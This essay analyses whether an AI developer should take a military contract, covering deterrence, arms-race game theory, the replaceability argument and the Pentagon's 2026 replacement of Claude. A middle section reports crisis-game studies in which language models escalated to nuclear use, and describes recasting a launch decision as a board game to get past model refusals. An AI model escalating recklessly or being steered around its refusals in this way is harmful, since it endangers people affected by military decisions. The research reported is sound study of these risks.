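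A government can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it revealed a secret way into a rival's power grid, the rival would find the flaw and repair it. Revealing how target-ranking software works would also make it less useful, though to a lesser degree, because an enemy who knows what the software looks for can hide it or build decoys. A general in Beijing can try American commercial models, but he can't see how well the Pentagon has connected the classified versions to its sensors and weapons. He may therefore underestimate them and attack, or overestimate them and panic.

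Governments can partly get around this by showing results. An exercise in which a fleet shoots down hundreds of drones reveals little code, and a real war reveals more. But Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that AI could generate elaborate deceptions, a "fog of war machine" that hides what each side can do, and a rival who suspects such a deception will discount the exercise.

Rivals must also believe that the owner would use its advantage. This is easier to believe of AI than of nuclear weapons, because using drones and cyberattacks is less likely to end civilization. But that also makes the owner more tempted to use them first. The best-known American operations of early 2026, the raid in Venezuela and the campaign in Iran, were not defenses against an invasion. AI that makes such operations easier may deter other governments from attacking the United States but also lead the United States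 to attack them more often.

### When a lead invites an attack

A stronger defense can fail to deter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival would gain 100 from winning a war, has a 50% chance of winning, expects to lose 30 in the fighting, and values peace at 30. Attacking is worth 20, less than peace, so the rival holds back. American AI then cuts the rival's chance of winning to 40%, which lowers the value of attacking to 10. If nothing else changes, deterrence is now stronger. But suppose the rival also concludes that the United States will be able to disarm it at will in three years, and so values peace at only 5. It now attacks because attacking is worth more than peace, even though its chance of winning has fallen.

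This matters most for nuclear weapons. A country feels safe from a nuclear first strike if enough of its own weapons would survive to hit back. Hendrycks and his coauthors describe AI that could track submarines, locate mobile launchers, or run a missile shield good enough to stop retaliation. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might disperse its weapons, give more officers authority to launch, or strike while it still could.

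Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI because of the same capabilities. He worries that AI could find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and concludes that democracies must not fall behind. But if Washington would be terrified of a China with these capabilities, Beijing would feel the same about the United States. Amodei could reply that someone will develop them anyway and that a democracy would be less likely to abuse them. That may be true, but it wouldn't deter China unless the Chinese government believed it too.

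A short lead is also risky for the country that holds it. If American planners thought they had two years of superiority before China caught up, some would want to settle Taiwan's status in that time. A modest advantage that lasts is probably safer than a large one that both sides expect to disappear.

### Language models in crisis games

Deterrence can also fail because leaders misread each other, and AI advisers could make that more or less likely. Researchers have tried to find out which by having language models make decisions in simulated crises. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in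 rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

Three experiments in 2026 used newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models for a single move at the end of a game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions written by international relations scholars.

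| Study | Models and size | How it worked | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash; 21 games, 329 turns | Both sides chose at once from a 30-step ladder, and the side that escalated further gained territory | Tactical use in 95% of games, threats of all-out nuclear attack in 76% |
| Touchent | Nine models; 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them always won | In English, from 0% (Claude Opus 4.6, when not losing) to 100% (GPT-5.2) |
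| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models; 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Five options from no escalation to nuclear use, with no right answer | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, actual use in under 2% |

The 95% and 2% figures are closer than they look. Payne counted games in which anyone used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one, meant for the battlefield) at least once, and an average game had about 31 moves. If every move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. The rules of Payne's game can explain much of the remaining gap, since they rewarded whoever escalated further. King's College London's publicity piece, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), makes the figures harder to compare because it applies the 95% to threats, although Payne also gives that figure for actual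 tactical use.

Payne's results seem to count against deterrence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had stronger nuclear forces but lost to both rivals because they had learned that it would not use its weapons. In games about a rising and a declining power, models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so their reasoning partly repeats the instructions.

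All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated its choice to all-out war. That isn't very reassuring, since real crises have accidents too.

The models' advice changes easily, which is the most useful finding for a developer. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one. In Touchent's experiment, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The English rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out its analysis in English. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some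 runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may reflect bias or the two countries' real doctrines.

None of these experiments measures what happens when an officer asks a model for advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, though he noted that militaries already use models for decision support. Military staff can ask follow-up questions, check the facts and ignore the answer. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures can't show that models are more warlike than generals. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, complain of "alarming headlines" about such experiments. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

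The games show that restraint in one test is poor evidence of restraint in another, so a developer should test the version it will deliver, with the customer's own instructions and tools, and repeat each test many times. It should pay particular attention to refusals. Touchent presented the decision whether to launch as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, would not answer when asked directly. The Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, and such a model might answer the direct question.

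A careful human could catch bad advice, but Hendrycks and his coauthors fear that officers under time pressure will click "accept, accept, accept". They propose letting software handle many minor engagements but requiring explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. This division seems sensible, as long as someone can tell in the moment which attacks are escalatory.

### What deterrence would justify

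If deterrence works, it best supports uses that make an attack likely to fail without threatening a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the sample offer, these include maintenance paperwork and summaries of foreign messages that give warning of an attack. They also include ranking targets in an invading fleet, but not ranking nuclear submarines or mobile launchers as targets. Some military planners would disagree, because destroying launchers could save American cities once a nuclear war had begun, but that benefit must be weighed against a higher chance of such a war. The phrase "all lawful purposes" covers all these uses, so the deterrence argument supports a narrower contract than the one on offer.

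The deterrence argument supports work for states that face a serious threat of attack and are not planning one. Amodei gives priority to helping Ukraine, and to helping Taiwan against cyberattacks. The United States qualifies mainly where its forces protect allies such as these. Being a democracy is not enough, because an elected government can start a war. The argument does not support a raid to capture a foreign president, for example.

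It is harder to say **how long** the argument holds. Amodei describes the next several years as the critical period, and Hendrycks and his coauthors see their standoff as a way to gain time for inspections and agreements. A developer that accepts either view should want a short contract and should decide again at each renewal whether the work still makes war less likely. The sample offer's two-year term suits that. But the Pentagon took until October 2026 to remove Claude after the dispute in February, so a developer that may want to leave should agree on a handover period before it signs.

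## Would taking part speed up a military AI race with China?

Weapons that one country buys to deter an attack can frighten its rival into buying more of its own. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. No world government protects states, so each must protect itself without knowing what the others intend. If the United States buys AI to defend Taiwan, Chinese generals may think it is preparing to attack China and buy more AI in response. American generals then take those purchases as proof that they were right to worry, and both countries have spent money without becoming safer.

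The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models add another problem, because a rival can't even tell whether they are military. The same model can answer customers' questions and analyze intelligence, or plan deliveries for a shop and for an army.

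Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, contrasts general-purpose AI with Aegis, an American missile defense system. Hickey writes that Vladimir Putin supported deploying Aegis in the Black Sea in 2009 because it could do little against Russian missiles, so the United States could show that it was worried about Iran. Rivals don't get the same reassurance from a model that can do almost anything. Hickey adds that a company's choice of partners, such as the Pentagon, affects how rivals read its intentions.

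That is a reason for a developer to hesitate, but perhaps a small one. Chinese planners can assume that the US government will obtain any powerful American model it needs, whether or not the developer has signed a contract. Hickey also thinks models could reduce suspicion by helping analysts sift satellite images and check that states are keeping to treaties. The summaries of intercepted messages in the sample offer might also reduce suspicion somewhat, if they showed that a feared attack was not coming.

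### Two games

The case for restraint depends on what each country would gain from arming while the other does not. The table gives invented payoffs to one country in two standard games. Higher numbers are better, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This country arms alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
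| This country holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Arming gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival arms. So both countries arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Holding back together is now the best outcome for everyone, and the only reason to arm is fear that the other side will. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. The average payoffs are:

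- holding back: 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*
- arming: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Holding back is better if *q*, the probability that the rival also holds back, is more than one half. The threshold is higher if being caught unprepared is worse. If holding back alone were worth −3 instead of 1, a country would need to be more than 83% sure that its rival would hold back too.

Which game the United States and China are playing, and how it will go, depend mostly on three facts. The first is whether a lead in military AI is worth more than mutual restraint. Amodei thinks a lead could be decisive, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rivals to sabotage anyone who gets too far ahead, which makes a lead less attractive and suggests a stag hunt. The second is how quickly a country that fell behind could catch up. The third is whether each country can see what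 the other is doing. In a stag hunt, inspections can make each country more confident that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they help only if the countries expect to keep dealing with each other and can punish cheating.

The answer may also depend on how the AI is used. Keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions looks like a stag hunt, because neither government gains if the other's software mistakes a flock of birds for a missile attack. Swarms of attack drones look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

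### Racing and safety

A race can also make the technology more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

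A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity: at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams then cut precautions until none of them would gain by changing its safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Setting *μ* at 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

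| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. Letting teams know each other's capabilities usually does too, because a team that sees a close competitor has more reason to cut corners. Both results have exceptions. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. When capability matters little relative to risk-taking and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

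The model simplifies military competition by assuming a single finish line, whereas armies add capabilities year after year. It also doesn't imply that signing the sample offer would add a competitor, since the developer is already training frontier AI. A contract is more likely to affect the race by increasing enmity between competitors or by rewarding speed over precautions.

The Pentagon rewards speed. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote in the department's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend.) He also told officials to arrange for the military to get new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. In the terms of the model, this puts pressure on developers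 to choose a lower *s*. A developer that signs a contract could resist this pressure by insisting on enough time to test each military version.

### What the Chinese military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) was buying AI on a large scale before the Pentagon signed its July 2025 contracts with the four American developers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyzes 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It reports that 1,560 organizations won at least one, with state-owned companies and research institutions in the lead.

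McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe more recent notices for language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". Other notices covered DeepSeek tools for translation, for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". These uses are much like the ones American developers are asked to support, though some are more aggressive.

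But a notice shows only what a unit wants, not whether the unit has it or how well it works. McFaul and Bresnick say that public documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. They also found that some PLA experts had warned that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

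### What each side is reacting to

Neither pair of researchers links any of these purchases to an American developer's contract. Cheung and Lau point to China's wish to rely less on foreign technology and its policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The timing fits their explanation, since the Anhui notice appeared four months before the July 2025 contracts. But Anthropic had already put Claude on a classified platform when the notice appeared, so the timing doesn't rule out a reaction to earlier American work.

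Access to chips seems to matter more to the race than AI developers' military contracts do. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese processors, which matters more when the United States restricts its best chips. The PLA still wants the American chips too. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

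General progress in models can also help the PLA directly. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A developer could refuse every Pentagon contract and still help the PLA in this way. Detecting and blocking this copying may slow Chinese military AI more than refusing the sample offer would.

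The effect of budgets is harder to isolate, but the sample offer is small compared with private investment. Hegseth's strategy refers to "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in American AI, and the full $200 million offer is at most 0.1% of that. Chinese planners would be aware of that investment even without the contract.

Chinese officials do make statements in response to American contracts. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, and quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position who called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". Spokesperson Mao Ning replied, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), that Washington asks technology companies to "directly serve" its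 military aims, and that China would protect its networks with "all measures necessary". Each side presented its own steps as a response to the other's, as expected in a security dilemma.

Eight days later Jiang Bin, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, answered a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He warned of a future like that of *The Terminator* and said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control. Such statements are easy to make and serve Beijing's interest in making the United States look reckless. They don't show that the PLA bought anything because of a contract.

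American officials cite China often, though not consistently. In its annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Hegseth's January strategy refers to an "AI arms race" and "adversaries" but never names China. Two weeks later the Pentagon published a National Defense Strategy that made deterring China a main aim but mentioned AI only once, in connection with factories, according to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) quotes that strategy as promising a favorable balance of power, but "not for purposes of dominating, humiliating, or strangling China". Chinese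 officials who read both strategies have to decide whether to believe that assurance or Hegseth's calls for "Military AI Dominance".

The Pentagon also cited China in its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. According to SecurityWeek, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he had presented Anthropic with scenarios, including one involving a Chinese hypersonic missile, and the company had offered an exception for each. He decided that exceptions would not work, and the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use". When CBS News asked why the military would not put Anthropic's limits in writing, he said it had to be prepared for "what China is doing". The evidence that fear of China influenced the American contracts is therefore stronger than the evidence that those contracts affected Chinese purchases.

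### Would China go ahead regardless?

Supporters of military work often say that China will build military AI whatever American companies do. The procurement records support the claim that China will adopt it. Chinese strategists think AI could help the PLA narrow the gap with the American military or overtake it, and they would have that motive even if every American developer refused military work. The records provide much less evidence about how fast the PLA would move, or whether it would take risks such as letting drones choose targets, if it felt less threatened.

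Opponents reply that talk of a race helps to create one. There is some evidence of this in the United States. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests and concluded that China's fast purchasing should spur American leaders to reform their own purchasing and experiment more quickly. That may be good advice, but a Chinese analyst could read Hegseth's strategy and recommend the same to Beijing.

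The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that several Chinese commentators argued that Anthropic and other companies had promoted the Chinese threat to show their own strategic importance, and so strengthened the government's claim to control their technology. The Atlantic Council notes that Beijing benefits from this story. It is still plausible, because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and military leaders who accept that comparison would likely want the company's product without conditions.

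There is therefore good evidence that China will continue developing military AI, but not that it will do so regardless of what the United States does. The claim that talk alone created the race has even less support, since the PLA has its own military reasons to develop AI. Developers should also treat what they say about China and whether they take military contracts as separate decisions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while continuing to warn about China, and a company could supply the Pentagon without calling for dominance.

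### How far one developer can move the race

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the nearest thing to a test. It caused real disruption, but Claude was then alone on the classified networks, and the Pentagon now has eight other suppliers. A refusal now would probably slow American adoption by much less. (Whether other companies' readiness to step in excuses a developer that signs is a separate question.)

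A developer with a much better model could have more effect. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August newspaper report reposted by ChinaTechNews, said senior National Security Agency officials had argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency could still use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, the sort of ability Beijing would notice.

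A refusal would probably affect China less than it would affect the Pentagon. Suppose that Beijing sees a stag hunt and puts the chance of American restraint at 5%. If one company's refusal raises that to 7%, arming is still by far the better choice. Even 7% may be too high, since many Chinese commentators on Anthropic concluded that a company can't keep its limits against the demands of the state.

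The terms of a military contract may affect the race more than whether a developer signs one. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" doesn't specify what the Pentagon will not do, so a cautious rival will assume the worst. Published exclusions would be more reassuring, but only slightly, because nobody in Beijing can check them on a classified network. Hickey suggests that governments restrict particular weapons platforms, since outsiders can observe hardware more easily than software, but this requires an agreement between states.

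Such an agreement has proved hard to reach. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without adopting binding rules. A group of government experts has worked on a possible text, but the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. China's defense ministry says it wants the UN at the center of AI governance, but China has yet to show which limits it would accept on its own weapons.

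The talks add little to the effect of one developer's refusal, because rules on autonomous weapons would probably not cover decision support, including the target ranking in the sample offer. But in light of the talks, a developer could write into its contract a right to renegotiate if governments agree on rules, and until then keep its model out of weapons those rules might prohibit.

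## Does it matter that someone else would do the work?

If the developer turned down the sample offer, another company would probably accept it. Some people conclude that refusing would protect nobody, so the developer may as well sign. Philosophers were discussing this "replaceability argument" long before companies sold AI to militaries.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably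 push the research harder.

Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce, and by that standard George should obviously take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would probably develop more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. He thought a person's integrity depends on that difference.

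The developer has a weaker excuse than George because it doesn't need the money. The contract would add 1% to its revenue. But his other reason for accepting might apply if the developer would do the work more carefully than its replacement.

### "It makes no difference"

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains that Glover agreed with the utilitarians on the main point, that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference to the outcome. But he thought people claim to make no difference far too often.

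An action that barely changes a large problem can still greatly affect individuals, which people sometimes overlook. A donation too small to end a famine may save someone's life. Similarly, a mistaken strike caused by a model may kill the people in a building while hardly changing the war.

People also ignore harms that are spread thinly. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits leave the whole village hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for taking 100 beans, or one whole lunch.

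Stan reported that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If he is right, AI saves about four hours of staff time per strike. An army could plan any one of those strikes without AI, but it might not manage a thousand in a day.

Glover's bandit example doesn't fully answer the replaceability argument, because each bandit does take some beans. If a rival would supply an identical model on the same day, the developer's decision seems to change nothing. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which the result is bad if enough people do something, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference.

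Derek Parfit offered an answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

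Parfit's principle fits the Pentagon's present arrangements better than George's case does, because eight companies have already agreed to supply the classified networks, while George's rival has done nothing yet. If several of their models contribute to an unjust attack, none of the companies can excuse itself by pointing to the others. However, the principle applies only if the companies could have prevented the attack by refusing together. It would not apply if the army would have launched the attack anyway with older software.

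### From jobs to contracts

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill applied the argument to choosing a job. If Sophie saves ten lives a week working for a charity, and the next applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill thought the same reasoning could excuse some harmful work. If Sophie joins a petrochemical company, does no more damage than the engineer who would otherwise have been hired, and gives much of her salary to good causes, some people gain and nobody loses. He included the arms industry among the "morally controversial" careers that this reasoning might cover.

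His main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A developer can't easily copy him, because secretly giving the Pentagon a worse model would cheat the customer and could get soldiers killed. The developer also differs from Sophie unless it gives the proceeds away, since her donations make her choice better than leaving the job to someone else.

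80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, retreated from the argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It apologized for having presented a misleadingly simple version, partly in defense of potentially harmful jobs. Employers sometimes can't find anyone else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the second best. Above all, replaceability shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

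### A calculation for the sample offer

A developer can at least make a rough estimate. Let *p* be the chance that a rival supplies the model if this developer refuses. Let *d* be the harm the rival's version would do, relative to the developer's own, so that *d* = 1 means equal harm. If signing leads to an expected harm *H*, refusing leads to *pdH*. The share of the harm that a refusal averts is therefore

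1 − *pd*

If a developer refuses work that a rival is 90% likely to take on, the effect depends on how harmful the rival's version would be. Refusing cuts expected harm by 28% if the rival's version would be 80% as harmful as the developer's, but raises it by 8% if the rival's version would be 20% more harmful. Refusing increases expected harm once the rival's version is more than about 11% more harmful.

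*d* matters just as much as *p*, though people who use the replaceability argument talk mostly about *p*. The value of *d* depends on which harm they fear. If they fear that AI will help an army win an unjust war, a rival's less capable model is less harmful and *d* is below 1. The same model is probably more harmful if they fear that software will mistake a hospital for a barracks, so *d* is probably above 1 in that case. A rival that agrees to remove more safeguards also raises *d*.

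The same reasoning applies to a contract's benefits. If a rival would protect Taiwan's networks almost as well, the developer adds little by protecting them. A company therefore can't consistently tell its critics that someone else would do the work anyway while telling its recruits that the country's defense depends on them. It could argue that a rival would provide the same protection and cause more harm, but it would need evidence about the rival's model.

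**Delay** makes refusal more effective. If a rival needs six months to get a model working on classified networks, it can serve only three-quarters of the two-year term. Refusing then averts 46% of the harm when *d* is 0.8, and 19% when *d* is 1.2. Without the delay, refusing in the second case would have increased the harm. The delay also postpones whatever good the model would have done.

**Price** probably matters less. MacAskill points out that controversial jobs pay more because fewer people want them. A developer's refusal could similarly leave the Pentagon with fewer bidders and higher prices, but a department in a hurry is unlikely to give up on AI because a contract costs $250 million instead of $200 million.

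The **example** a refusal sets could matter more. Williams thought George's decision was too private to influence anyone, but a frontier developer's refusal would be in the news. Suppose each capable rival has a 50% chance of accepting the work, independently of the others, and *d* is 0.8. The last column shows the results if the developer's example lowers each rival's chance to 40%.

| Capable rivals | Chance that at least one accepts | Harm averted by refusing | Harm averted if the example works |
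|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 3 | 88% | 30% | 37% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 20% | 21% |

The example a company sets by refusing matters most when few others could do the work. With eight rivals, it achieves little unless it persuades nearly all of them. Companies also watch each other, so they may all hold out or all give in. Glover called this kind of process a spiral, as when a party that loses some voters looks like a loser and then loses more. A government can also start a spiral by punishing the first company that refuses.

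All these numbers are guesses, and the people making them often have a reason to guess high. A sales team that wants the contract will easily believe that a rival is about to take it. Glover discussed a similar danger, that people who accepted the "no difference" excuse in principle would use it to rationalize terrible behavior.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a real case to compare with these guesses. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth's order soon afterwards barring military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, "effective immediately". But the military itself did not stop immediately, because Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its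 services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

The Pentagon found a willing replacement within hours. OpenAI announced its agreement for the classified networks the same day, as Scientific American recounts, but getting the replacements to work took much longer. In early March, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a CBS News report that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran. Amodei did not object. He told the Pentagon he wanted to be sure that troops would not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", Fortune (2026) reported.

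Different parts of the military moved away from Claude at different speeds. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said that his service would not use Claude in the Maven targeting system (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, 2026). But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The last of the work had moved by early October, so the move took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth allowed.

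The replacements seem to be good enough. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Both men have an interest in saying so, since Michael led the talks with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. Even if they are right about performance, moving classified systems to new models over seven months must have taken a lot of staff time and money that could have been used elsewhere.

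In the calculation, *p* turned out to be 1 or close to it. However, the delay did not take AI away from anyone, because the military kept using Claude while it installed the alternatives. A developer already on the Pentagon's network may only cause an awkward handover by refusing, whereas one that has never supplied the Pentagon can cause a real gap.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's refusal achieved nothing. The company was not trying to stop the Pentagon from using AI in Iran. It had refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so what matters is whether its replacements will support those. Scientific American reports that OpenAI hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash against its first agreement. If those limits hold, the dispute lowered *d* even though it could not lower *p*. (How much influence each company gained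 over its terms is a separate question.)

The next refusal will probably be less disruptive. Michael said that relying on a single model, from any developer, had been a mistake and that his main aim was now to have several. If a developer leaves in 2027, its customer may be able to switch within days.

### Scarce models and free ones

MacAskill's argument works best for jobs with many applicants of nearly equal ability. Classified AI work was not like that while Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks. If Anthropic had refused at the start, the Pentagon might have waited a year or more for an equivalent, though it would surely have pressed other companies to hurry. Anthropic was much easier to replace by the time it did refuse.

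A company can also be hard to replace for one task but not for others. The National Security Agency, for example, could still use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software flaws despite the ban. The government evidently made this exception because it doubted that another model would do as well.

Open-weight models have the opposite effect. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Sankar listed Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model, among the Pentagon's replacements for Claude. Nvidia is a willing supplier, but the maker of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies and may never learn who is using them.

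How much this strengthens the replaceability argument depends on the task. Plenty of models can process the maintenance paperwork in the sample offer, so a refusal would delay it by a few weeks at most. Only the best model may be able to find software flaws that everyone else has missed. Ranking targets probably falls in between, because much of the work is gathering and matching data, which Maven already does. An army that runs its own copy can also retrain the model to refuse less and leave out the developer's classifiers, so *d* may be well above 1 for deliberate misuse.

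The argument that someone else would do the work is most convincing for paperwork, which needs little justification anyway. It is less convincing for the most advanced cyber operations, where a developer with the best model could make a large difference by refusing.

### What one may do oneself

A developer that was certain to be replaced would still have to ask whether doing the work is morally permissible. 80,000 Hours pointed out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. MacAskill accepts a similar limit. He distinguishes controversial careers from "reprehensible" ones, such as hitman or concentration camp guard, and doesn't defend taking the second kind even if others would.

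People who reject the limit call it squeamishness. They say George cares more about keeping his hands clean than about the people his more zealous rival will help to poison. Williams took that charge seriously and did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In another of his cases, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept.

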